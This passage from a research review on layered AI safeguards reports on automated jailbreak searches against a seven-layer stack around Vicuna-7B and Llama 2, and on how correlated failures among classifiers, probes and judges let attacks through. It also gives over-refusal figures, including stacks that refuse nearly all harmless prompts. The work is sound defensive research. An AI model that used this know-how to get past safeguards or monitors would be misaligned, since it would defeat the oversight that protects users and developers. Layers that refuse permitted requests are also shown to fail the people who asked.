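| Exactly one | 159 | About 1,010 |
| All three Gemma models and no others | 43 | About 3 |
| All seven | 18 | Almost none |

The failures were therefore far from independent, even across three companies, but the table doesn't make the cause clear. Only 520 of the roughly 3,200 malicious prompts came from a collection of plainly harmful instructions. Most of the rest were attempts to override a model's instructions, and many of these may have had little chance of producing harm. Such a wide spread in difficulty creates correlation by itself. The same judge also marked all the answers, so the judge's mistakes could look like shared failures.

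Mishra and colleagues attribute the 43 Gemma-only failures to shared training data and methods within the family, which is probably part of the reason. But the Gemma models also answered harmfully about twice as often as the others, so a moderately difficult prompt could draw harmful answers from all three and from no other model even if the three had nothing special in common.

These were refusal failures in separate models, not misses by the layers of one stack, but they bear on the common idea of diversifying a stack by buying a classifier from another company. Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer added only a few points to agreement that was already high, and Goel and colleagues found their capability trend among models from different developers. A different supplier may still help with particular weaknesses. Any of the Llama or Qwen models would have given a safe answer to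 the 43 prompts on which only the Gemma models failed, but changing the supplier would not have helped with the 18 on which all seven models failed.

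## What happens when a stack of safeguards is measured?

Little of the evidence on correlated failure comes from layers that guard the same model. Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose formula for joint failures appeared earlier, tried to fill this gap in August 2026. They put seven layers around a small language model and attacked each layer separately, then the whole stack. The layers failed together far more often than independent layers would, though the experiment couldn't show that this was due to anything the layers share. Even so, the result shows that a developer who estimates a stack's strength from tests of single layers can be badly wrong.

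### Seven layers and two attacks

The main protected model was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 that gives harmful answers fairly readily under attack. The seven layers were:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks prompts that contain improbable strings of text
- an anomaly filter, another check for strange-looking text
- an early probe, which reads activations from an early part of the network
- a middle probe, which reads activations from halfway through
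- a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters, which checks both the prompt and the answer
- a priming prompt, which is extra text that makes the model more inclined to refuse
- a perturbation vote, which runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer of whichever kind, refusal or compliance, is more common

Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the filters and probes so that each would flag about 1% of ordinary instructions.

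The attacks tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. One attack was a long automated search that tried a median of 720 prompts for each request. The other used a language model to write prompts and tried only 24. Each attack ran three times with different random choices, which gave 300 attempts on each layer. A separate language model judged whether the answers were harmful. The last column of the table shows how often each arrangement refused 100 harmless prompts.

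| Layer in use | Breach rate, long search | Breach rate, language-model attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Perturbation vote | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |

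Some layers appear to do slightly worse than no layer at all, but runs against a layer involved more search than runs without one, so the difference doesn't show that those layers helped the attacker.

Only the guard classifier made a large difference against the long search. The perturbation vote helped a little, and the other five layers had no measurable effect. Those five did work against some other prompts. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests when they arrived in plain form, but none of the prompts that the long search produced. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from an older attack that relies on strange text, but none from the long search.

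### Are the same requests vulnerable behind every layer?

Two layers can be vulnerable to the same request even if no single prompt defeats both. For example, the long search might get a poison recipe past the middle probe with one prompt and past the likelihood filter with another. To measure this overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests the search got past each layer, and calculated φ for every pair of layers.

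For the fifteen pairs that don't include the guard classifier, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the search three times against the model with no safeguard, and the average φ between those runs was 0.620. That agreement must have come from the requests, the protected model, the attack and the grading, so the similar values for the fifteen pairs aren't strong evidence of shared blind spots.

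This control is the most useful part of the study because it shows how high φ can be when there are no layers to correlate. Five of the fifteen pairs exceeded 0.620, by at most 0.026. The control's three values ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so a difference of 0.026 is well within the noise.

Most of the agreement arose because some requests were easy to get answered and others were hard, whichever layer was in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each request's difficulty by how often the search succeeded on it with no safeguard. Controlling for this reduced the average φ for the fifteen pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Using a second method, which fitted difficulty as a hidden quantity for each request, they attributed 83% of the association to difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for separately written programs, except that here a request can also be difficult for the attacker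 because the protected model itself resists it.

So the layers were not independent, because a φ of about 0.620 is far from zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured agreement across all six layers at once, and the layers scored 0.58 on a scale where independent layers would score 0. But they could not attribute this dependence to anything the layers have in common, because the same attack produced as much agreement without any layers.

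The comparison was also unlikely to reveal a shared blind spot. Five of the six layers hardly affected the long search, so testing two of them was almost the same as testing the unprotected model twice, and their φ was bound to be close to the control's.

The two probes are the clearest example of this problem. They read the same network and learned from the same examples, so they were the pair most likely to fail together. Their φ was the highest of any pair, both before the correction for difficulty (0.646) and after it (0.268). But neither probe blocked any prompts from the searches aimed at it, so this overlap is weak evidence of what the two probes can and can't recognize.

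The early probe had apparently learned to recognize topics or styles more than harm, and may not have been detecting harm at all. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the same test set, it scored the harmful one higher only 64% of the time. But it identified the source collection 87% of the time when the prompts came from two collections of harmless text.

The six pairs that include the guard classifier had a φ between 0.014 and 0.110. The failure rates in these pairs are so unequal that φ would be low however much the failures overlapped, so the low values don't show near-independence. For the guard classifier and the likelihood filter, the maximum possible φ is about 0.11, and the measured value was 0.110. This means the filter caught essentially none of the requests that the classifier missed.

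### Do two layers fail on the same prompt?

To get through a deployed stack, a single prompt has to pass every layer, and overlap between separate attacks doesn't quite measure that. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore collected the 100 final prompts from each of eight searches, one against each layer and one against the unprotected model. They ran all 800 prompts through every layer, and through the unprotected model as a control.

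| Layer | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | Breach rate | φ with the unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Early probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Anomaly filter | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Middle probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| Priming prompt | Doesn't block | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| Perturbation vote | Doesn't block | 57.0% | 0.440 |
| Guard classifier | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |

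The likelihood filter and the early probe had a φ of 1.000 with each other, the highest possible value, because neither blocked anything. Every prompt reached the model, and the model gave the same answer in both cases. Without the control in the last column, nobody could distinguish this result from two working layers with the same blind spot. A shared blind spot would be alarming because the filter checks for improbable text while the probe reads activations.

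Most of the other pairs have a similar explanation. For 18 of the 21 pairs, the smaller of the two layers' values in the last column predicted the pair's φ to within 0.040. The pairwise numbers therefore mainly measured how much each layer changed the result, rather than whether the two layers had similar weaknesses. The three exceptions were the pairs formed from the priming prompt, the perturbation vote and the guard classifier, the three layers that changed the result substantially. Even for these pairs, φ was at most 0.055 lower than predicted.

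The same prompts also worked almost equally well against most layers. Excluding the guard classifier, prompts found by searching against one layer succeeded against that layer 71.7% of the time and against other layers 69.5% of the time. The search may have mostly found ways to defeat the protected model, which several of the layers did nothing to prevent. This is a simpler explanation than an attack on one safeguard carrying over to another.

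All of these figures come from one repetition, so there is no estimate of how much they would change if the searches ran again.

### Three figures for the same stack

A developer who has tested layers separately can multiply their breach rates to predict how much the stack will let through. For the six layers other than the guard classifier, this gives 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.74 × 0.73 × 0.72 × 0.65, or 14%. A more careful method is to count the requests that the search got past every layer in the separate tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed made this count, then attacked the six layers together.

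| How to get the figure for six layers | Breach rate |
|---|---|
| Multiply the single-layer rates | 14% |
| Count requests breached in all six separate tests | 47.3% |
| Attack the assembled stack | 57.3% |

The measured breach rate was four times the 14% predicted by multiplying the six single-layer rates. The main reason is that multiplication counts the model's own resistance six times, not that the layers have correlated blind spots. The unprotected model resisted the long search 26% of the time, and each single-layer rate already includes that resistance. Six layers that did nothing would each show a breach rate of 74%, and multiplying those rates would give 16%. Almost all of the protection implied by the 14% prediction therefore comes from the repeated counting.

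A fairer calculation counts the model's resistance only once. It starts from 74% and reduces this by the very little that each layer adds, which gives about 64%. That is somewhat worse than the 57.3% Alotaibi and Ahmed measured, so a rough assumption of independence does not overstate the protection here once the double counting is removed.

The 47.3% figure is closer to the truth but still too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed found the same kind of gap for four pairs of layers, which let through 6.7 to 8.7 percentage points more when run together than the overlap of their separate tests indicated. The gaps for the pairs and the six-layer stack were larger than chance would easily explain. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute them to interactions between layers running together.

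Randomness in the attack may explain most of the gap instead. The search sometimes fails by chance on a request that it could have breached, and the overlap leaves out any request on which this happens even once. Consider two runs against the model with no safeguard, each breaching 74% of requests, with a φ of 0.620. By the joint-failure formula, about 67% of requests are breached in both runs. A developer who mistook these runs for tests of two layers would predict that the pair lets through 67%, but the real figure with no layers is 74%. This 7-point gap arises without any interaction between layers, and six separate tests give the search even more chances to fail. Whatever the cause, Alotaibi and Ahmed are right that a developer shouldn't use the overlap as a forecast.

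A prediction based on overlap can also be too high, because a prompt has to get past every layer at once and there may be few prompts that do. In an earlier version of their study, with the same protected model and the same kinds of layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from the overlap that six layers would let through 19%. When they attacked the assembled stack, nothing got through, because their search never found a prompt that all six layers would accept. They have since changed the layers' thresholds, among other things, and the stack now lets through 57.3%. Finding no breaches may be due as much to a weak search as to strong safeguards.

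Adding layers helped in the six-layer stack. The best single layer, the perturbation vote, let through 64.7%, and the other five layers reduced breaches by a further 7.4 percentage points. Based on the overlap between layers, the expected reduction was 17.4 points. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone.

All seven layers together, including the guard classifier, let through 2.3% of attempts, compared with 3.0% for the classifier alone. The difference is two breaches in 300 attempts, too small to count as an improvement. The experiment could not have found a large improvement, because the classifier left so few breaches for the other six layers to prevent.

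### A strong layer against the wrong attack

The guard classifier was much weaker against the language-model attack than against the long search, whose results alone would make it look like the only layer worth having. It let through 19.3% of attempts by the language-model attack and 3% of attempts by the long search, although the language-model attack had only a thirtieth as many tries. Three repetitions of the language-model attack gave 22%, 17% and 19%, so the higher rate did not come from one lucky run. Fifty-five attempts got past the classifier only with the language-model attack, and six only with the long search.

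Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that about 81% of attempts still failed against the classifier, but 78% of attempts by the same attack failed against the model with no safeguard, so the 81% figure overstates the classifier's contribution. The comparison is slightly unfair to the classifier because the attack searched more when facing it, but the classifier clearly helped much less than it did against the other attack.

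The priming prompt, by contrast, made no difference against the long search but cut the success rate of the language-model attack from 22% to 7%, more than any other layer did. A more persistent version of that attack might overcome it too. Still, a developer who tested only with the long search would have kept the guard classifier and removed the priming prompt, while one who tested only with the language-model attack would have done the reverse.

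The difficulty of individual requests also changed between the two attacks. For each layer other than the guard classifier, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which requests each attack breached, and found a φ of 0.114 to 0.213. The attacks succeed at very different rates, which keeps φ below about 0.3 in most cases. Even allowing for this limit, a request that is easy to breach with one attack may be hard to breach with the other.

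The first finding did hold for both attacks. Runs of the language-model attack against the unprotected model agreed with one another at a φ of 0.296. Among the fifteen pairs of layers that excluded the guard classifier, only one exceeded this, by 0.030. Controlling for difficulty removed 48% of the association for this attack, compared with 71% for the long search. The results for both attacks therefore leave the cause of the dependence unsettled, but the amount of dependence varied with the attack as well as the layers.

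### What happened to harmless requests

Each of the 100 harmful requests has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject. The unprotected model refused 8 of the harmless requests, and with a single layer added, the total was between 8 and 39. Many of the layers refused the same prompts. Sixty of the 100 harmless requests drew a refusal from at least one of the seven arrangements. If the arrangements had refused independently at the same rates, the number would have been 81.

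This overlap should reduce the number of requests a veto rule refuses, but the stack Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled refused 83 of the 100, including 23 that no layer had refused when tested alone.

The extra refusals appeared because two of the layers change the model's input. The priming prompt adds text, and the perturbation vote alters the prompt itself. The model may answer a question with either change alone but refuse it with both. These changes also affect the activations that the probes read. A calculation based on separate tests can't include these effects, because they occur only when the layers run together.

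The stack refused 398 (99.5%) of another 400 harmless prompts, which were chosen because models tend to refuse them needlessly. The unprotected model refused 16% of them.

Adding the other six layers to the guard classifier prevented perhaps two more breaches in 300 attempts and raised refusals of the matched harmless prompts from 26% to 83%. Alotaibi and Ahmed built the stack to measure its layers, and nobody would deploy it in this form, so the 83% doesn't indicate how often a well-designed stack would refuse harmless prompts. But the interaction between layers that produced this rate could occur in any stack where one layer rewrites another's input.

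### A second protected model

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work with Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily than Vicuna. With no safeguard, the long search succeeded 14.7% of the time. The guard classifier reduced this to 1.3%, and the full stack let through none of the 300 attempts.

This result is unimpressive because the stack did not answer ordinary questions. It refused all 100 matched harmless prompts and all 400 of the others. Without any added layers, Llama 2 already refused 50% of the first set and 88% of the second.

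The six-layer stack let through 6.3%, while the estimate from the overlap of the separate tests was again too low, at 1.3%. The best single layer, the priming prompt, let through 5.3%, so adding the other five brought no visible benefit.

The no-safeguard control was much less reliable on this model. Its three values, 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, varied widely because the attack succeeded on so few requests that a few changes could shift φ substantially. After two repetitions, Alotaibi and Ahmed had a control of 0.504 with no pair above it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. The third repetition lowered the average to 0.304, with eight pairs above it, so the Vicuna result no longer seemed confirmed. Difficulty accounted for 34% of the association on this model, about half its share on Vicuna.

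Block rate, another common measure, can be misleading. The middle probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts on Llama 2, compared with 30 on Vicuna. A developer could easily report the Llama 2 result as 64% protection. But the probe's results still had a φ of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model, because nearly every prompt it blocked would have failed anyway.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) makes the same criticism of safety monitors in general. It counts how many of 344 requests got past both monitors in a pair in the conditions where the protected model answered them, with each pair allowed to flag at most 1% of harmless prompts. For WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, two guard classifiers, 163 requests got past both, close to the 149 expected if their misses were unrelated. For gpt-oss-safeguard and a monitor called Latent Guard, 190 got past both,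 compared with 192 expected. The misses in these pairs were close to independent, yet about half of the requests got past both monitors because each monitor alone missed so many.

Adding a layer may even make a model easier to breach. When the long search attacked Llama 2 through the perturbation vote, it succeeded 50% of the time, more than three times the rate with no safeguard. Most of the increase came from the prompts, which also worked unusually well on the unprotected model. The same prompts from that search breached the model 53% of the time with the vote and 42% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

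The vote could plausibly do harm because it relies on small changes to an attack prompt usually spoiling the attack. If the model's refusals are more fragile than the attack, most of the altered copies will get harmful answers, and the vote will return one of those instead of a refusal. On Vicuna, the vote reduced breaches on the same prompts, so a developer couldn't predict its effect on one model from a test on the other.

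### How far the seven-layer results reach

Both protected models have about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, Vicuna is Llama 2 with further training on conversations that users shared. Using both therefore tests the safeguards across two styles of further training but only one base model.

Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected a shared base to explain the correlations. They never varied the base while keeping the layers the same, so their results neither support that explanation nor rule it out. They suggest that if weaknesses in the protected model's own safety training are responsible, improving that training should make the other layers' failures less correlated, but they didn't test this.

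Each attack in the study was also limited to one method, one prompt and one answer. A real attacker can switch between methods and spread a request over a long conversation. Other researchers have defeated pipelines of safeguards by working through the layers in sequence, so a better attacker might have breached these stacks more often.

The grades are another source of error. When the same language model graded an answer again, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. One of the two researchers checked 618 answers without seeing the grades and marked 494 as breaches, while the automatic graders had marked 402. Most of the 618 had been difficult to grade automatically, so the disagreement would be smaller over the whole set. When Alotaibi and Ahmed substituted the human verdicts, breach rates rose by up to 6 percentage points, and no pair stood out above the control. The human verdicts are still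 a weak check because they come from one person, who also helped to design the experiment.

The hardest limitation to overcome is that φ can't be estimated well for a layer that almost never fails, as the guard classifier showed. This kind of study is therefore most informative about weak safeguards. Developers now deploy stacks with better classifiers and probes than the ones tested, and measuring how their failures correlate would take many more attempts or much stronger attacks.

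### Agent actions without an attacker

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a related experiment that used newer models but no attacker. It studied agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running commands or deleting files. Some developers check each proposed action before it runs, using fixed rules, a language-model judge, or both. Yang collected 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The checks were a set of 174 text patterns and four judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models).

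| Pair of checks | Both miss, predicted under independence | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules (13.4% missed) and a judge (10.5%) | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges (10.5% each) | 1.1% | 5.2% |

These rows are typical of the rest. All six pairs of judges had a clearly positive φ, with a median of 0.342. The median was 0.002 for the four pairs that matched the rules with a judge. In these figures, a judge's request for human review counts as a catch, but it stops nothing if nobody is available to do the review. Counting these requests as misses raised the median for pairs of judges to 0.430 and left the median for pairs of the rules and a judge near zero, at 0.014.

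Unlike every layer that had an effect in the seven-layer study, the rules use neither the protected model nor any other language model, which may be why they missed different actions. But a φ near zero doesn't prove independence, which Yang tested separately. The rules and the judges missed so few of the same actions that Yang couldn't rule out a considerable correlation. Yang also couldn't determine how much of the correlation between judges came from difficulty. The estimated share ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other checks Yang used to measure difficulty and how review requests were counted.

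The low correlation also doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker. Yang notes that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection mostly about cloud services, which the rules weren't designed for.

Yang then added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when review requests counted as misses. This would look like a worthwhile improvement in a test of that layer alone, but the new rules stopped no additional actions in any stack that combined the rule layer with three judges, because the judges in those stacks had already caught everything that the rule layer newly caught.

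## Can layers be made to fail differently, and is it worth the cost?

Developers can make layers fail on different requests, but the cheapest methods help the least. Each method removes some of the causes of failure that two layers share and leaves others. The table lists the methods roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What the developer changes | Shared cause it removes | Shared causes it leaves |
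|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None | All of them |
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Base model, training data, policy, input |
| Training data | Gaps and wrong labels in one dataset | Base model, policy, input |
| Base model or vendor | Blind spots of one pretrained network, habits of one company's training | Public text that most companies train on, policy, often software and settings |
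| Kind of evidence (prompt, answer, activations or account history) | Disguises that work on only one of them | Policy, often the base model and labels |
| A check without a language model (fixed rules, access limits or human review) | Weaknesses that language models have in common | Policy, and any reliance on what other layers flag |

Running a second copy of a classifier at a different threshold adds no information. If one copy blocks everything scoring above 0.5 and the other blocks everything scoring above 0.3, the second already blocks whatever the first does. Under a veto rule, the pair behaves exactly like the second copy alone.

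### New seeds, new data and new suppliers

A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as a network's starting numbers, so two seeds produce slightly different classifiers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 100 seeds for each design (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Picking the best seed typically lowered the error rate by 0.3 percentage points, while the best design's error rate was 3.9 points below that of a simple one. This is only indirect evidence about how much combining seeds would help.

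Training classifiers on different datasets can fill gaps in any single dataset. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) describes a system of small prompt classifiers, each fine-tuned on its own dataset. The system consults a random selection of them for each prompt. This can't help with a kind of request that is missing from every dataset.

Some requests may also be hard for all the classifiers. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) maps the mistakes of several detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. Some detectors missed attacks in long structured documents, while another raised false alarms on harmless text. But the detectors' misses were most concentrated in one category of well-hidden attacks, much as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

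Results from mixing suppliers are inconsistent. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), researchers used three combinations of models from different families to detect false statements by chatbots, and none beat the best single model on any measure. They blamed correlated errors. This explanation fits the finding that models from different companies often give the same wrong exam answers.

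*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports more encouraging results for detectors that look for hidden triggers planted in AI models. In two rounds of tests, combinations of several teams' detectors had lower error than combinations from a single team. Five detectors from three teams did almost as well as the full set. A program had learned how much to rely on each detector, which may be one reason mixing worked better here.

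Using models from different suppliers also doesn't prevent failures caused by shared settings. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a limit of 16 tokens to return a safety score. None of them returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. Software that receives an empty reply may record a default score, and if that score means "safe", every request gets past all three models.

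### Four classifiers and one attack

Leong's June 2026 paper also tested whether a second classifier from a different family catches more. Two of the four classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are encoders, which turn text into numbers for labeling. The other two, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are decoders, which can also write text.

An automated search added 20 tokens to each of 100 harmful prompts to lower DeBERTa's harm score. DeBERTa then scored 49 of them as safe. A second classifier detected an attack if the gap between its score and DeBERTa's was larger than the gap on 95% of clean inputs.

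Text-Moderation was the best single partner and detected 46 of the 49 attacks. Llama Guard detected 37. Together they detected 48, and adding ShieldGemma caught no more. Each classifier's threshold allows false alarms on about 5% of clean inputs, so two classifiers wrongly flag 5% to 10% of clean inputs and three flag 5% to 15%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. Leong didn't adjust the thresholds to keep the combined false alarm rate constant. At a fixed rate, the second partner might add fewer than two detections.

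DeBERTa therefore paired best with the other encoder. Across all six pairs, whether two classifiers had the same architecture explained only 1.1% of the variance in how much their scores differed. If architecture made no difference, chance would produce an effect at least that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.070).

Six pairs from four classifiers can't settle the matter, though. Each classifier belongs to three of the pairs, so one unusual classifier can affect half the pairs. Only two pairs share an architecture, and only one of those includes DeBERTa, the classifier under attack. If Text-Moderation is good at recognizing these prompts, its pair with DeBERTa will do well for reasons unrelated to architecture.

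The published statistics also fit a calculation with 294 measurements (49 prompts times six pairs), but these measurements reuse the same prompts and classifiers. Drawing conclusions about architectures in general would require many classifiers of each type. Leong acknowledges that the pairs aren't independent replications and that the result doesn't show architecture to be irrelevant.

The experiment also measured disagreement after an attack on one classifier, not how often two classifiers miss the same ordinary request. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a different task, combining detectors of AI-generated images. Its least diverse pair was two versions of one detector with the same architecture. All three versions of that detector also used the same step to select parts of a picture. When that step failed on oddly shaped images, all three gave no verdict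 on exactly the same ones.

### What a probe adds

A layer that uses different evidence can catch disguised misuse that gets past another layer. For example, someone might spread a harmful task over twenty conversations, each innocent enough to pass a classifier that checks them one at a time. A layer that checks the account's history could detect the pattern.

The best evidence on this kind of difference comes from probes. Anthropic also tested combinations of layers on the 7,000 exchanges mentioned earlier, with every arrangement set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection of chatbot logs. It combined two layers by averaging their raw scores, so neither layer alone decided whether to refuse. Averaging a probe with a small external classifier let through far fewer attacks than using either alone, while averaging two external classifiers helped only modestly.

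The gain did not increase refusals on those logs. Anthropic chose each pair's weights on the same exchanges it used for the test, which makes every pair look somewhat better than it is. However, equal weights did nearly as well for the pair combining the probe and the classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* also compares four complete systems:

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Relative computing cost | Refusals in ordinary use |
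|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last two rows best show what the probe added, although the two systems guarded different Claude models. The clearest gain was an eightfold drop in the computation needed. Attackers also found serious weaknesses at a lower rate, but the rate for the system with the probe is based on a single discovery. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 discoveries on average, and one or none about half the time. The refusal rate rose by 14 per 100,000 queries.

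Google DeepMind's probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues compared their chosen probe with Flash itself, which they instructed to judge whether a prompt asked for help with a cyberattack.

| Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks hidden in a story missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
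| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The probe and Flash had different strengths even though they depended on the same base model. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result when its score was clearly high or low and sent the rest, fewer than 10% of prompts, to Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the lower error didn't come from flagging everything. But the margins of error overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the improvement in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

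Average refusal rates can hide frequent refusals of people who ask about dangerous subjects for good reasons. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on 70 harmful requests and 70 harmless ones about the same material. With a threshold set on other data, a probe on a Llama model blocked 69 of the harmless requests. Anthropic's probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the company's external classifiers did.

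Letting any one layer block a request alone makes this problem worse. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a layer that differs from the others adds more false refusals than a similar one, because it refuses harmless requests that the others would have allowed. A probe is therefore more useful when its score is averaged with other scores, or when it triggers a closer check, than when it has a veto.

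### Rules, access limits and people

Fixed rules inherit nothing from a base model. In the study of agent actions described earlier, the failures of rules and language-model judges were almost uncorrelated, but the rules missed dangerous actions they hadn't been written to cover.

An access limit can block misuse without recognizing a harmful request. If only approved laboratories can log in to a model, an outsider gains nothing by disguising a request. The limit can still fail if someone steals a password or an approved user has bad intentions, and it shuts out legitimate users who can't get approval.

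Human reviewers may differ most from the other layers, but a reviewer who sees only what a classifier has flagged will miss everything the classifier missed. To add real independence, reviewers also need to examine exchanges that no layer flagged, but a large service can do this only for a small sample.

Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that people can lose their independence from machines even when they see every case. Slightly altered inputs that reliably fool trained classifiers affect people much less, which suggests that people and machines fail differently. But people who read an AI system's output may adopt its assumptions, and those who supervise a usually reliable system tend to stop checking it. Ghanem's remedies include having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the machine's, and planting known problems among the cases they review.

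### Measuring independence in AI-built software

Ghanem's July 2026 proposal concerns software that AI models build, defend and test. If related models fill all three roles, the builder may introduce flaws that the defender and the tester both tend to overlook. Hiring a separate company to test the software doesn't prevent this, because both companies may use the same model. Models from different vendors share fewer training methods, but they usually still share much of their public training data.

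Ghanem therefore wants developers to measure independence for each pair of roles instead of inferring it from who employs whom. For a builder and a tester, the measure is:

ρ = (share of tasks with a flaw that the tester misses) / (builder's flaw rate × tester's miss rate on planted flaws)

Suppose the builder introduces a flaw in 10% of tasks, and the tester misses 20% of flaws planted by someone else. If these failures were independent, 2% of tasks would end with an undetected flaw. If the true figure is 6%, the tester misses 60% of the builder's flaws, and ρ is 3. A ρ of 1 indicates independence, and a ρ below 1 means the tester is better at catching this builder's flaws than those planted by someone else.

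The ratio is practical because a developer can calculate it without knowing how either model was trained, but it doesn't identify the cause of a correlation. Planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones a good builder leaves behind, which would raise ρ even for an unrelated tester. Giving several testers from different families the same two sets of flaws would help separate this effect from the effect of using related models. Weak testers can also look more independent than they are. One that misses half of the planted flaws can't have a ρ above 2, even if it misses every flaw the builder makes.

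Ghanem accepts that machines can supply some of the missing independence. A conventional program that checks for memory errors doesn't rely on a language model's learned assumptions about code, and neither does a mathematical proof. But these methods check software only against stated requirements, so they can't show whether the requirements themselves allow harm. The same problem arises when a safeguard's written policy has a gap.

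People would therefore keep responsibility for the requirements, answer for the results and have the power to stop the system, but they wouldn't have to approve every action. Machines could act quickly within limits a person had set in advance, as long as someone could reverse the actions afterwards. Ghanem notes that in a 2025 competition with no human intervention, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities.

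Nobody has yet measured whether builders, defenders and testers from one model family fail together across all three roles. Ghanem hypothesizes that they do, and related results such as the coding-agent experiment described earlier support this.

### One strong layer or several weak ones?

A developer could spend the money and effort for extra layers on improving one layer instead. This may be the better choice against a capable opponent who can study the whole stack and look for a request that gets past every layer. One method may defeat several weak layers with little extra work. A simpler system is also easier to check, because layers can interfere with one another, as they did in the seven-layer study.

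A single layer that misses 1% of harmful requests does as well as the earlier pair of layers that each miss 10%, provided the pair's layers fail independently. With φ at 0.3, the pair misses 3.7%. If an attacker makes 20 attempts, each with the same independent chance of success, at least one succeeds 18% of the time against the single layer and 53% of the time against the correlated pair. After 100 attempts, the figures are 63% and 98%, so even the single layer isn't enough against a persistent attacker.

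However, many people who misuse a model won't study its safeguards or make 100 attempts. A second layer can stop some of their requests even if its failures correlate with the first layer's. It may also delay a more capable attacker long enough for the developer to notice the attack.

How much a second layer helps depends on what attackers know. None of 50 attacks that Leong's search optimized against DeBERTa got past Llama Guard. In another experiment, the search had full access to two versions of the same classifier and attacked both together. It got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts they had originally recognized as harmful. Both tests were small, and Leong didn't try a joint attack on DeBERTa and Llama Guard.

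Extra layers also protect against faults. Suppose the strong layer normally misses 1% of harmful requests, but a software bug disables it on one day in 100, letting everything through. The developer adds a weak layer that misses 10% of harmful requests, including every request the strong layer misses when it works. The weak layer therefore helps only on the day of the fault, when it blocks 90% of harmful requests. This lowers the average miss rate from 1.99% to 1.09%. The two layers must run on separate software, or the same bug could disable both.

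The argument for one strong layer is more persuasive when a single successful attack could be catastrophic, as with a nerve agent. A developer facing that threat should give a weak extra layer little credit until capable attackers have tested it together with the rest of the stack. For ordinary misuse and faults, an extra layer is worth adding if it catches something new and its drawbacks are tolerable. A probe that takes almost no compute to run can meet that standard. ShieldGemma didn't meet it in Leong's test, where it caught no additional attacks and could only have added false alarms.

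## What can a developer claim about a whole stack?

Once a developer has chosen its layers, someone has to decide whether the whole stack is good enough to release the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind want to support such decisions with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for AI developers to explain why they consider a system safe enough.

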